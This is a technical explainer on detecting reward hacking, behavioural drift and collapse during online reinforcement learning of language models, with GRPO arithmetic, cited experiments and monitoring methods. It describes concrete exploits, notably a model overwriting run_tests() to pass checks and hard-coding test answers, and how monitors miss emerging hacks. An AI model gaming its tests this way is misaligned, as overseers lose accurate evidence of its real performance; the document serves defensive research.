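# Detecting reward anomalies and behavioural drift during online reinforcement learning, and halting updates

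## How online reinforcement learning works and how it goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it after a model has learned to write from large amounts of text, mostly to improve its mathematics, programming, conversation and use of software tools. The training is *online* when every update uses attempts by the current or a very recent version of the model, rather than a fixed set of old examples.

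That design can reinforce a behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. If the model happens on one, each update makes it more common in the next batch of attempts, and a few dozen rounds can be enough for it to become dominant. Whoever runs the training therefore needs to monitor it as it happens and be able to stop the updates before the behaviour becomes established, or undo them afterwards.

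The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy, from prompt to final output. A *training step* is one cycle of sampling rollouts, scoring them and changing the weights.

### One training step

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems from the LeetCode website and deliberately left a loophole open.

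Each step begins with 16 prompts. The policy writes 16 rollouts for each prompt, 256 in total. A program extracts the Python code from every rollout and gives it 0.5 points if the code compiles and a further 3.0 if it passes the problem's tests. The training software then turns these scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others on the same prompt. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. The updated policy then writes the next 256 rollouts. Wong and colleagues ran 400 of these steps.

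The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. A rollout can exploit the scoring by defining its own run_tests(), which overwrites the real one. It can then pass with a test that checks nothing and earn 3.5, the same as an honest solution.

Any score of this kind is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual sources: a reward model fitted to human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or a program such as a set of unit tests. All of them lose information. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a sound proof and a lucky guess the same score.

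Fresh rollouts are worth this trouble because they work better. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method discussed below, compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the current one. The results were close early in training, when the two models still wrote similar answers, but the online version, which used the current model's answers, did clearly better later.

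Online training uses either simulated tasks or live users. In simulated tasks, like the LeetCode problems, the developer controls the prompts and the scoring, can repeat a prompt sixteen times, and can often check afterwards whether an answer was actually correct. With live users, the prompts are real requests and the reward comes from what users do, such as rating an answer, correcting it, or accepting an edit. A user normally sees only one answer, so it is harder to compare a group of answers to the same prompt. The users also change from day to day, so a jump in reward may have nothing to do with the policy. A bad rollout also reaches a user before it has been scored.

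### Why a rare exploit can spread fast

The method from *DeepSeekMath* is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It computes the advantage of a rollout from the other rollouts on the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the LeetCode set-up, one prompt might produce fifteen rollouts that compile but fail the tests, scoring 0.5 each, and one that overwrites run_tests() and scores 3.5. The group mean is (3.5 + 15 × 0.5) / 16 = 0.6875, and the standard deviation is about 0.726. The exploit's advantage is (3.5 − 0.6875) / 0.726, or about 3.87, and each failure's is (0.5 − 0.6875) / 0.726, or about −0.26.

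The 3.87 is the square root of 15, and the size of the reward has nothing to do with it. Write *d* for the gap between the lone success and the rest. The success lies 15*d*/16 above the mean, the standard deviation is √15 × *d*/16, and *d* cancels. A success worth 300 points would get 3.87 as well. So would a rollout that merely compiles, for its half point, among fifteen that do not. (The figure assumes a standard deviation that divides by 16, the convention of Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Software that divides by 15 gives 3.75, and *d* cancels just the same.)

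Even a rare exploit can start to be reinforced. At 256 rollouts per step, a trick that the policy tries once in a thousand attempts turns up about every fourth step. If every other attempt at that prompt fails, the trick gets the largest advantage possible in a group of 16 rollouts with only two distinct scores. Honest solutions to hard problems get the same boost, as the method intends. But an honest solution to one problem is of limited use on the next, whereas overwriting the tests works on all of them, so updates from different prompts reinforce the same behaviour.

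An exploit gets a smaller push when other rollouts in its group also succeed. If *k* rollouts out of 16 succeed, each successful one has an advantage of √((16 − *k*)/*k*), which is 3.87 for one success, 2.65 for two and exactly 1 for eight. An exploit that appears beside seven honest solutions and eight failures therefore gets about a quarter of the push that it gets alone. This may partly explain why difficulty matters so much in the experiments. On the hard problem set, every unmonitored run by Wong and colleagues ended up exploiting the tests. On an easy set 60% did, and across all their easy-set runs the behaviour appeared about 70 steps later on average. Exploits also weaken the push towards honest solutions. A lone honest solution's advantage drops from 3.87 to 2.65 when an exploit joins its group. This is a small instance of the problem that *STAR-GRPO* (2026) set out to fix, in which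 one undeserved reward shifts the baseline for the rest of the group.

A group moves the policy most when its rollouts split evenly between success and failure, not when it contains a lone exploit. Bay and Yearick proved that, for rewards with two values, the update from a whole group is proportional to √(*k*(16 − *k*))/16, where *k* is the number of successes. The update is zero when all rollouts agree, and one success in 16 produces a little under half of the maximum. Without the division by the standard deviation it would produce under a quarter, so the division roughly doubles the relative weight of a rare success. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised this extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts as a bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, in which the exploit's advantage is 2.81 and does depend on the size of the reward. *Your Group-Relative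 Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that on hard prompts the group estimate is too *low* for successful rollouts. This happens because the group estimate is capped at √15, whereas a one-in-a-thousand success would have an advantage of about 32 if measured against the policy's true success rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation does the most harm when every attempt in a group fails. In a group of sixteen failures, the only variation in reward comes from any small auxiliary rewards, such as one for apparent progress, and the division scales these differences up to the size of those between success and failure. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) traced catastrophic training failures in long tasks with rare successes to the standard-deviation term alone. With the mean-only advantage, which omits the division, the outcome was benign.

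*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly an established exploit can take over. The experiment was tiny, with GRPO runs that lasted 20 rounds and used 320 rollouts in total. The share of answers that a flawed checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both shares moved in the same direction in all five repetitions. The checker already accepted many of the starting model's wrong answers, so the results are evidence about how an exploit spreads, not how a model discovers one.

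By the same formula, when all 16 rollouts use the exploit and score 3.5, every advantage is zero. The prompt then no longer affects the weights, so the reward can't push the policy back.

### Hacking, drift and collapse

*Reward hacking* means obtaining a high proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. For example, a model that earns a point for every customer-support ticket it closes might learn to close tickets without answering them. Wang and colleagues sort real cases by what the policy exploits. Their categories range from surface features such as length and flattery, through invented reasoning and the manipulation of a judge, to tampering with the tests themselves. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. This condition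 is very easy to meet and establishes only that hacking is possible, so somebody still has to examine the run to learn whether it is happening.

*Behavioural drift* is a sustained, unintended change in the policy's behaviour relative to an earlier copy. It can happen even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward. Suppose a model trains on mathematics with a checker that can't be fooled. Its answers stay correct and the reward is accurate, but two hundred steps later it uses numbered lemmas to reply to a user's note about a bereavement. Searching the training rollouts for cheating would not reveal this change.

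Real drift often has a mundane software cause. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's catalogue of failures on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes a model that began reciting retrieved documents because the update covered text returned by its search tool as well as its own. He also describes answers that grew longer without becoming more correct, which he attributes to how the software averaged the update over tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found a length bias but traced it to averaging within each response, which is roughly what Verma recommends as a fix, though both present Dr. GRPO as a remedy.

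In *numerical collapse*, the optimisation itself breaks down. For example, a healthy run might receive a few enormous updates at step 90, and by step 95 the policy writes the same half-sentence in reply to every prompt and earns zero reward. Collapse can also be less obvious. In the most common form Verma describes, entropy (the spread of the policy's output probabilities) falls until all rollouts on a prompt are nearly identical, leaving no meaningful differences to compare.

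Reward hacking, drift and collapse need different detection methods. Reward hacking shows up when someone checks the task results independently of the reward. Drift shows up when the model is compared with an earlier copy, preferably on prompts outside the training tasks. Collapse shows up in the entropy, the size of the updates and the spread of rewards during training. Verma gives typical windows of 20 to 50 steps for entropy collapse, 50 to 150 for hacking by repetitive text, and 100 to 300 for drift that keeps increasing the distance from the starting model. These windows come from one author's small runs and are not a sound basis for setting alarms.

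One failure can also lead to another. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that rewards on very easy and very hard prompts may have a small standard deviation, and that dividing by a small number can make the gradients (the direction and size of the weight change) unstable. So the rare-success prompts that give an exploit its best start can also cause numerical instability. The growing-distance drift that Verma describes is already partly reward hacking, since in his account the policy gains reward by exploiting the reward function as it drifts.

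The more practical worry is probably that hacking and drift can look like other faults or like normal progress. All 16 rollouts on a prompt may score the same because the policy has mastered it, cannot do it at all, or cheats on it every time. Such groups are also common in healthy training. *PAPO* (2026) recorded a rise in their share from about 40% to 69% over one run on a 7-billion-parameter model because the model was improving. A hack that makes every output short and identical looks like entropy collapse on a dashboard. Drift towards longer answers can pass for deeper reasoning if the reward is rising too.

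### The reference policy, checkpoints and ways to respond

The *reference policy* is a frozen earlier copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began, that serves as a fixed baseline for measuring change. The original form of GRPO also uses it in training. Its objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's output probabilities differ from the reference policy's.

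*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues for dropping the penalty on distance from the reference policy when a rule-based checker supplies the reward. Unlike a learned reward model, a rule does not become unreliable on text that differs from some training set, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to the reference. The LeetCode loophole is a fair objection, because the rule there was wrong from the start, although the penalty did not prevent the exploit either, since Wong and colleagues kept it on throughout. An auditor needs the reference policy whether or not training uses the penalty, and should keep a private copy because some training schemes replace theirs during the run. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, for example, resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, which also resets the measured distance to zero.

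A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, with whatever else the software needs to resume from that point. A run can only be rolled back to a checkpoint that still exists. Verma had runs crash around step 80 because checkpoints filled the disk, and his fix is to keep only the latest two and mirror them to outside storage. This is risky unless the mirror keeps older checkpoints. If a run saves every 50 steps, a failure begins at step 140 and the alarm comes at step 240, the two remaining checkpoints are from steps 150 and 200, and both contain the failure. The 100 steps between the start of the failure and the alarm are the *detection delay*.

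The mildest response to an alarm is *screening*, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. In the worked case, if the software removes the exploit before computing advantages, the fifteen remaining scores are equal and the prompt has no effect on that step. If it removes the exploit afterwards, each failure keeps its advantage of −0.26, and the update still pushes the policy away from the failures and towards other outputs, including the exploit. A developer can also keep the flagged rollout and subtract a penalty from its reward. A *freeze* stops all changes to the weights, though the model may keep running, and gives people time to read rollouts. A *rollback* restores weights from before the failure and discards all training since then, including any useful progress. As a last resort, the developer can end the run.

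### Recall and false positives

Which response makes sense depends on how far one can trust the alarm. A *monitor* is any automatic check that scores rollouts or training statistics for signs of trouble. Its *recall* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose that one step of 256 rollouts contains 16 exploits and that a monitor produces these invented counts:

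| | Exploits | Harmless rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 228 |
| Total | 16 | 240 |

The monitor's recall is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 12 out of 240, or 5%. Half of its flags are still wrong, because harmless rollouts outnumber exploits fifteen to one. Earlier in the run, when only one of the 256 rollouts is an exploit, the same monitor raises about 13 false flags per step and catches the exploit three times in four. An individual flag is therefore weak evidence when a warning would be most useful. A sustained rise in the number of flags is better evidence.

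Recall also changes as the policy changes. In another task by Wong and colleagues, the policy learned to pad short biographies with invented facts. Their *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, had a recall of 68% on the data used to build it, but about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. It therefore missed roughly twice as many hacks as the first figure would suggest.

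## Preparing a baseline and estimating risk before the run

A monitor that raises thirteen false flags per step looks alarming unless someone has already run it on the starting model and seen the same number. Every other measurement in a training run also needs a baseline, and some baselines can't be collected afterwards.

### What to record before the first update

The frozen reference policy is more useful if the developer samples it heavily. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) drew 1,024 answers to each of 992 programming problems, about a million in total, before doing any reinforcement learning. If an odd behaviour appears at step 60, an auditor with such a sample can check whether the model already did it before training, how often, and on which problems. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,024 answers to one problem, its rate on that problem is very probably below 0.3%, and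 if it never occurs in the whole million, its average rate is probably below about three in a million.

Every saved checkpoint should also answer one fixed set of prompts. Training prompts change from step to step, so a change in the training rollouts may only mean that the problems got harder. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three known loopholes. They showed every checkpoint the same finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what would make the tests accept it if it didn't solve the task. Other models graded the replies. The share of exploits that a checkpoint could fully explain passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints that were hacking in under 5% of rollouts, those with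 high scores hacked in 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. They chose the 35% mark to describe the curves, so an alarm set in advance might do worse. The questions also need worked examples of known exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* lists a simpler idea as something to test, which is to plant "canaries", problems with an easy loophole, in the evaluation set.

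Scores on a fixed set still vary by chance. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined lists of prompts that a model supposedly cannot learn. With 32 answers per prompt, the lists from separately trained models overlapped by 75% (prompts on both lists as a share of prompts on either). Lists from two rounds of sampling a single unchanged checkpoint overlapped by only 80%, so sampling alone could account for about four fifths of the disagreement. Sampling the reference policy twice before the run shows how large a change in scores to ignore.

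Tests held out from the reward can show when a proxy reward rises without a matching improvement at the task. In the runs by Beigi and colleagues, the pass rate on the flawed training tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. EleutherAI logged the gap between the results of a secure checker and an exploitable one, and found that code that is buggy but not written to exploit the checker also creates a gap, because weak tests miss the bugs. The developer should therefore measure the gap on the starting model and treat only growth beyond that baseline as a warning.

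Logging each reward component separately shows which one is driving an increase. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments with a hidden bonus for using an arbitrary word such as "silver". The total reward was (1 − *w*) × task score + *w* × bonus. With *w* at 0.3, the total would rise from 0.63 to 0.79 if the task score fell from 0.9 to 0.7 while the word went from never appearing to always appearing. The run would look healthy on a dashboard that plots only the total. Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the bonus within groups peaked within two steps of the hack's takeoff, which it defined as the point when half of all answers used the word. Variance within a group is always highest when half its answers earn the bonus, so the peak is more useful for confirming a hack than for warning of one.

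The part of the baseline that takes the most compute is measuring how much each metric normally varies across runs that differ only in their random seed. Wong and colleagues ran every setting ten times and added runs on a repaired task without the loophole, which show how the metrics change when the model improves without exploiting it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a supervised fine-tuning project, training variation was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-item benchmark. Some metrics can also vary more than others across the same runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three-seed standard deviations of at most 0.5 points for the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter coding model, but 3.3 points in one setting for the share of solutions that hit a resource limit. An alarm set at two points from the average would almost never go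 off by chance on the first metric, but would go off in about half of healthy runs on the second in that setting.

Three seeds are too few to estimate any such range reliably. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With ten seeds, this narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Most developers couldn't repeat their largest runs ten times, so they will usually have to estimate the spread from smaller models or shortened runs, and it may not carry over to the full run.

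### When hacking counts as having begun

A warning can only be early relative to some agreed starting point. Deng and colleagues call this the *onset*. If *H*ₜ is the share of rollouts at training step *t* that hack, and τ is a chosen threshold, then

t_τ = min { t : *H*ₜ ≥ τ }

The onset, t₅₀, is the first step at which the hacking share reaches the threshold τ, set to 0.5. If a run never reaches the threshold, its last step is recorded as the onset, which understates how late hacking might have begun.

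The step at which half of all rollouts are hacked, t₅₀, is a late reference point for judging whether an alarm is early. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the planted word went from appearing in almost no answers to about half of them in roughly 20 steps. If that rise were steady, with 256 rollouts per step, nearly 1,300 hacked rollouts would enter the updates before t₅₀. An alarm five steps before t₅₀ would count as early, although about 38% of rollouts would already be hacked.

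Beigi and colleagues instead require a hacking rate of 25% at two consecutive evaluations, to guard against one unlucky batch. This places the onset near step 164. Hacking was still at about 40% near step 180, so a 50% threshold would have increased the 40-step lead of their questions to more than 55 steps without making the questions any better. Wong and colleagues use a relative rule, which classifies a model as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers. On problems that the model rarely solves, this can happen while exploits are still uncommon.

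Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the estimated onset of reward hacking depends on the thresholds used to define it. They trained Qwen3-4B against an AI judge with a planted bias, such as a bonus for self-praise. They defined onset as the first step at which two smoothed signals both passed their thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that showed the bias. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and reported the most common onset step with the full range. The range was steps 91 to 95 in one run, and 301 to 443 in another where the bias favoured a rigid format that was hard for the model to produce. A claim that a detector gave 50 steps of warning would therefore be meaningful in the first run but mean very little in the second,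 where the choice of thresholds alone can shift onset by up to 142 steps.

### Predicting the onset with SimHack

Even a well-defined onset is known only after the compute for the run has been used. SimHack is an attempt to forecast it. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems, totalling over 19.3 million rollouts and about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs covered 33 training recipes, which differed in starting model, prompt order, rollouts per prompt, learning rate and other settings. In 305 runs, the loophole was the overwritten run_tests() function from the first section. In the other 20, the prompt displayed example tests and the model could hard-code their answers. A program labelled every rollout as correct, hacking or other.

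The simulator ignores the model's weights and keeps just three probabilities for each prompt, one for each label. A simulated training step works as follows:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step and draw a set of behaviours for each from its current probabilities.
2. Compute the advantage of each draw within its group, as GRPO does.
3. Use these advantages to adjust the probabilities on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

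The adjustment acts on log-odds. Each prompt starts with the logarithms of two ratios, correct to other and hacking to other, and training adds an offset Δ to each. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) + η [A × Δ(t) + b]

where η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens the changes made so far, and b adds new ones. Both A and b depend on the batch. The simulator learns one set of numbers for how strongly an outcome on each prompt influences the others, and another for how strongly each prompt responds. An exploit on one problem can thereby raise the hacking probability on hundreds.

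Under steady pressure, the hacking rate stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. For example, if a prompt starts at 20% correct and 0.1% hacking, adding 3 to the hacking offset raises hacking to only 2%, but adding another 3 raises it to 29%.

For the main test, they fitted the simulator on ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a single recipe. They then simulated eight unseen recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, 100 times each, and compared the results with ten real runs per recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between the predicted and real order of the recipes was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. This gap partly reflects variation between seeds, since five runs are too few to estimate the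 typical onset precisely.

One recipe with a lower learning rate slightly reduced the average error by contributing an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because its runs mostly ended without reaching 50%. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator was barely better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack (a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%). A cautious developer should care more about these early runs than about the median.

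The ten small reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. That figure excludes the compute for drawing about a million samples from the starting model. The approach therefore saves compute mainly when a developer wants to compare many recipes for the same model.

### Why the starting rate can mislead

The starting model's hacking rate is simpler to measure than running the simulation, but it isn't a reliable substitute. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial rate can take much longer to reach t₅₀. Part of the reason is that the training recipe also affects the onset. Using more rollouts per prompt made hacking start earlier, as did putting easy problems first. Another is that some exploits spread more readily than others. In the task with visible examples, wrong code that happened to pass the examples was common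 at the start, but the much rarer hard-coding eventually took over.

In the planted-bias runs, when hacking began may also have depended on how often the bias accompanied successful answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared how often the bias appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise were roughly half as high in successful answers, and hacking began at steps 460 and 478. For three biases that were about equally common in both, hacking began between steps 68 and 116. Training reinforces a habit that accompanies good answers along with the answers themselves. This evidence comes from only six runs, though, and the comparison can't be made before training because it uses the first 60 steps.

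Prime Intellect, by contrast, reports that the starting rate does predict speed. In its story-writing test, a word present in 7.81% of initial answers reached half of all answers in 11 steps, one at 1.56% took 18, and one at 0.31% took 45. A word at 0.16% had reached 47.7% after 100 steps and was still climbing, so being rare did not stop a word from spreading. The two findings are compatible because these runs used one prompt, one recipe and one kind of exploit, so little except the starting rate varied. The rates are also all whole multiples of 1/640, so the rarest words may have appeared only once or twice in the initial sample, too few times to rank them reliably.

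### Choosing a safer order of prompts

SimHack can be used in practice to choose between training recipes. Deng and colleagues simulated a collection of prompt orders, picked four hand-made ones that looked promising, and ran real training with them. On average, these runs reached t₅₀ 96.6% later than runs with four ordinary orders (random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first, and hack-prone problems last). Their accuracy on honest solutions before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. All the hand-made orders were designed to delay hacking, and the comparison includes none that were rejected after simulation, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from selecting orders by simulation and how much from the designs themselves.

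SimHack can also rank prompts by how strongly hacking on them spreads to other prompts. The top-ranked problem had a rollout that returned memorised answers for particular grid sizes and zero for everything else. A developer could inspect or remove high-ranking prompts before training, which would serve a similar purpose to Xiaomi's screening of environments.

All of this evidence comes from two loopholes, two small Qwen3 models and a shared pool of problems. The method also works only for a known hack that a program can detect. An exploit that the labelling program misses would be labelled "other", and the simulator gives outcomes in that category no influence on later behaviour. The simulator would therefore predict that the exploit would not spread, however fast it spread in the real run.

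### Estimating exploits that are still rare

Direct sampling becomes expensive when an exploit occurs once in a million attempts. A later EleutherAI study tried *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on coding problems followed directly by exploitative solutions, with no reasoning in between.
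2. Let the donor reason and answer. In about 34% of cases it still produces an exploit, usually after reasoning openly about one.
3. Insert the opening words of that reasoning into the original model's own reasoning and let it continue.
4. Count the resulting exploits, weighting each by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that the original model would have written those opening words and *q* is the probability that the donor would.

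If the original model would write an opening once in a million attempts and the donor once in a hundred, each exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. The average over all attempts estimates the natural exploit rate. This estimate is unbiased in theory, but in practice a few openings carry nearly all the weight, and if the donor seldom writes them, the estimate is far too low.

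EleutherAI checked the estimates on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, by drawing up to 64 ordinary answers per problem at successive checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. For a run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each, it implies that the model will almost certainly never find an exploit by chance. The measured rate would produce about 30 exploits over the same run, even if training did nothing to encourage them. By checkpoint 76, the estimate is too high instead, exceeding 100%.

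The early misses occurred because openings that already mention cheating fail to reproduce the first exploits, which looked like accidents of ordinary problem-solving. Of the 56 exploits that ordinary sampling found at checkpoint 15, 62.5% came after reasoning with no exploit-related words. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed 10% of answers. When a case that exceeded 10% was paired with one that did not, the first had the steeper slope in 90% of pairs at the first cutoff and in all pairs at the second. Predictions based on openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were no better than chance. But only six cases exceeded 10% and ten did not, and just two of those ten came from the model trained on exploits,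 so the test mostly separated that model from others trained on unrelated material. The subject model also learned through supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. A rising estimate might justify closer sampling of that kind of exploit, but a low estimate is no reason to consider a run safe.

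## Checking whether rising reward reflects real improvement

Most people watch the reward during a run, but it rises whether the policy is learning the task or exploiting the scoring. In the LeetCode set-up, 200 rollouts that solve their problems and 200 that overwrite run_tests() add the same amount to the reward curve. Telling the two cases apart requires a second measurement that the exploit doesn't raise.

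### What to compare with the reward

The most direct check is a held-out score, such as the pass rate on the complete tests that Beigi and colleagues kept out of the reward. This score can reveal a problem late, since in their runs it rose along with the reward until about step 100. Open-ended writing has no hidden tests, so the score has to come from people or from a judge model that isn't used in training.

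A held-out score can't reveal a flaw it shares with the training reward. If the hidden tests run in the same process as the policy's code, code that overwrites run_tests() defeats them too. Similarly, a training judge and a held-out judge trained on similar data may both overrate long answers.

Comparing the logged components of the reward needs no extra scoring, but how to interpret them depends on the stage of training. If a formatting bonus accounts for nearly all of the rise in the first few steps, that could be harmless, since a required format is easier to learn than mathematics. It is more worrying if the bonus is still rising at step 200 and the task score has started to fall.

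Learning and reward hacking both eventually make the rewards within a group uniform, so the spread within groups can't distinguish them by itself. Comparing easy and hard problems may be more informative. Real improvement usually comes on easy problems well before hard ones, whereas an exploit that works everywhere should make groups uniform on both at about the same time. A developer could therefore plot the share of uniform groups separately for problems that were easy and hard for the starting model. This is a guess based on how exploits spread, and it would need testing before anyone relied on it as an alarm.

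### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a policy keeps optimising a flawed proxy. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

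Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

true reward = *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the run, the logarithm is natural, and the starting policy scores zero. The derivative with respect to *d* is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

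log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, log *d* is 1.5 at the peak, so *d* is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The true reward there is *b* × *d*, or about 1.79. It falls back to zero when log *d* = *a*/*b*, at a KL divergence of about 148 nats. The policy is then no better than when training began, although its proxy reward is at its highest yet.

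The top of the curve is nearly flat. In this example the true reward is 1.71 at 10 nats and 1.66 at 40, so stopping at half the ideal distance gives a true reward about 5% below the peak. The flatness also makes the peak hard to detect. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the fall between 20 and 40 nats is about 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores keep that spread, a developer would need about 450 independent answers from each checkpoint for the fall to equal two standard errors. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints should reduce that number. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that peaks at step 300 would reach 40 nats by about step 425.

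Nobody knows *a* and *b* during a real run, because fitting them takes true rewards at several distances, which the developer lacks. They also depend on the proxy. As the proxy models grew, *b* fell smoothly and *a* hardly changed. Small errors in *b* move the estimated peak a lot, because the peak depends on *b* exponentially. In the example, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41 if *b* is really 0.35, and to about 11.5 if it is 0.45. The developer can't get the constants from the reward curve either. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, and at large distances those scores rose roughly linearly with *d*.

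Their analysis also explains why a widening gap between proxy and held-out score is weaker evidence than a falling held-out score. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so when the proxy rises by 2, true quality rises by 1. The gap keeps growing for as long as training works, even though the policy is improving. This kind of noise alone would never make true quality fall, so a fall suggests that the policy has moved to answers that the proxy scores inaccurately, such as very long ones when the proxy was trained on short ones.

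A limit on the KL divergence is not a safe substitute for a held-out score. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and a policy that learns to overwrite one function may well be such a case. A suitable limit also depends on the optimisation method. With best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the weights alone and returns the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the gold score peaked and began to fall at a much smaller KL divergence than with reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty to the training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not improve it at any given KL divergence, though the researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

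Later work has mostly extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The same formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. The curve's height and the position of its peak must both depend on that number, so the useful question is how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support.

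A peak estimated for one proxy therefore doesn't apply to the next. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh labels during the run, with the distance *d* split into *k* equal stages. If *a* and *b* stay the same, the final true reward rises by *b* × *d* × log *k*. In the example, four stages would raise it from 1.8 to about 4.3 at the same total distance. This gain is calculated rather than measured, and they expected the formula to break down for very short stages.

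The experiment measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, so the curve doesn't show whether the gold model's scores differ from what people want. The researchers also thought the 2022 policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for stronger ones.

### Finding outliers in a reward model's latent space

A developer who has no true reward to compare with can look for answers unlike those of the starting model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model, InfoRM, whose internal representation is meant to make such answers stand out.

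An ordinary reward model can use anything in the text that happened to accompany human preference, including sheer length. InfoRM has to pass its information through a narrow channel, known as an information bottleneck:

1. A language model with an extra layer converts each answer into a mean and a spread for each of 128 or 256 numbers.
2. The software draws one random vector from that distribution. The space of these vectors is the *latent space*.
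3. A small network predicts the reward from the vector alone.

For each pair of answers that a person has ranked, training maximises

log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) − β (KL₁ + KL₂)

where *r*₁ is the reward of the preferred answer, *r*₂ that of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Each KL term measures how far that answer's distribution lies from a fixed standard normal distribution. Keeping any detail of an answer pushes its distribution away from the standard one and adds to the penalty, so the model tends to keep only details that improve the ranking. In their tests, β = 0.1 worked best.

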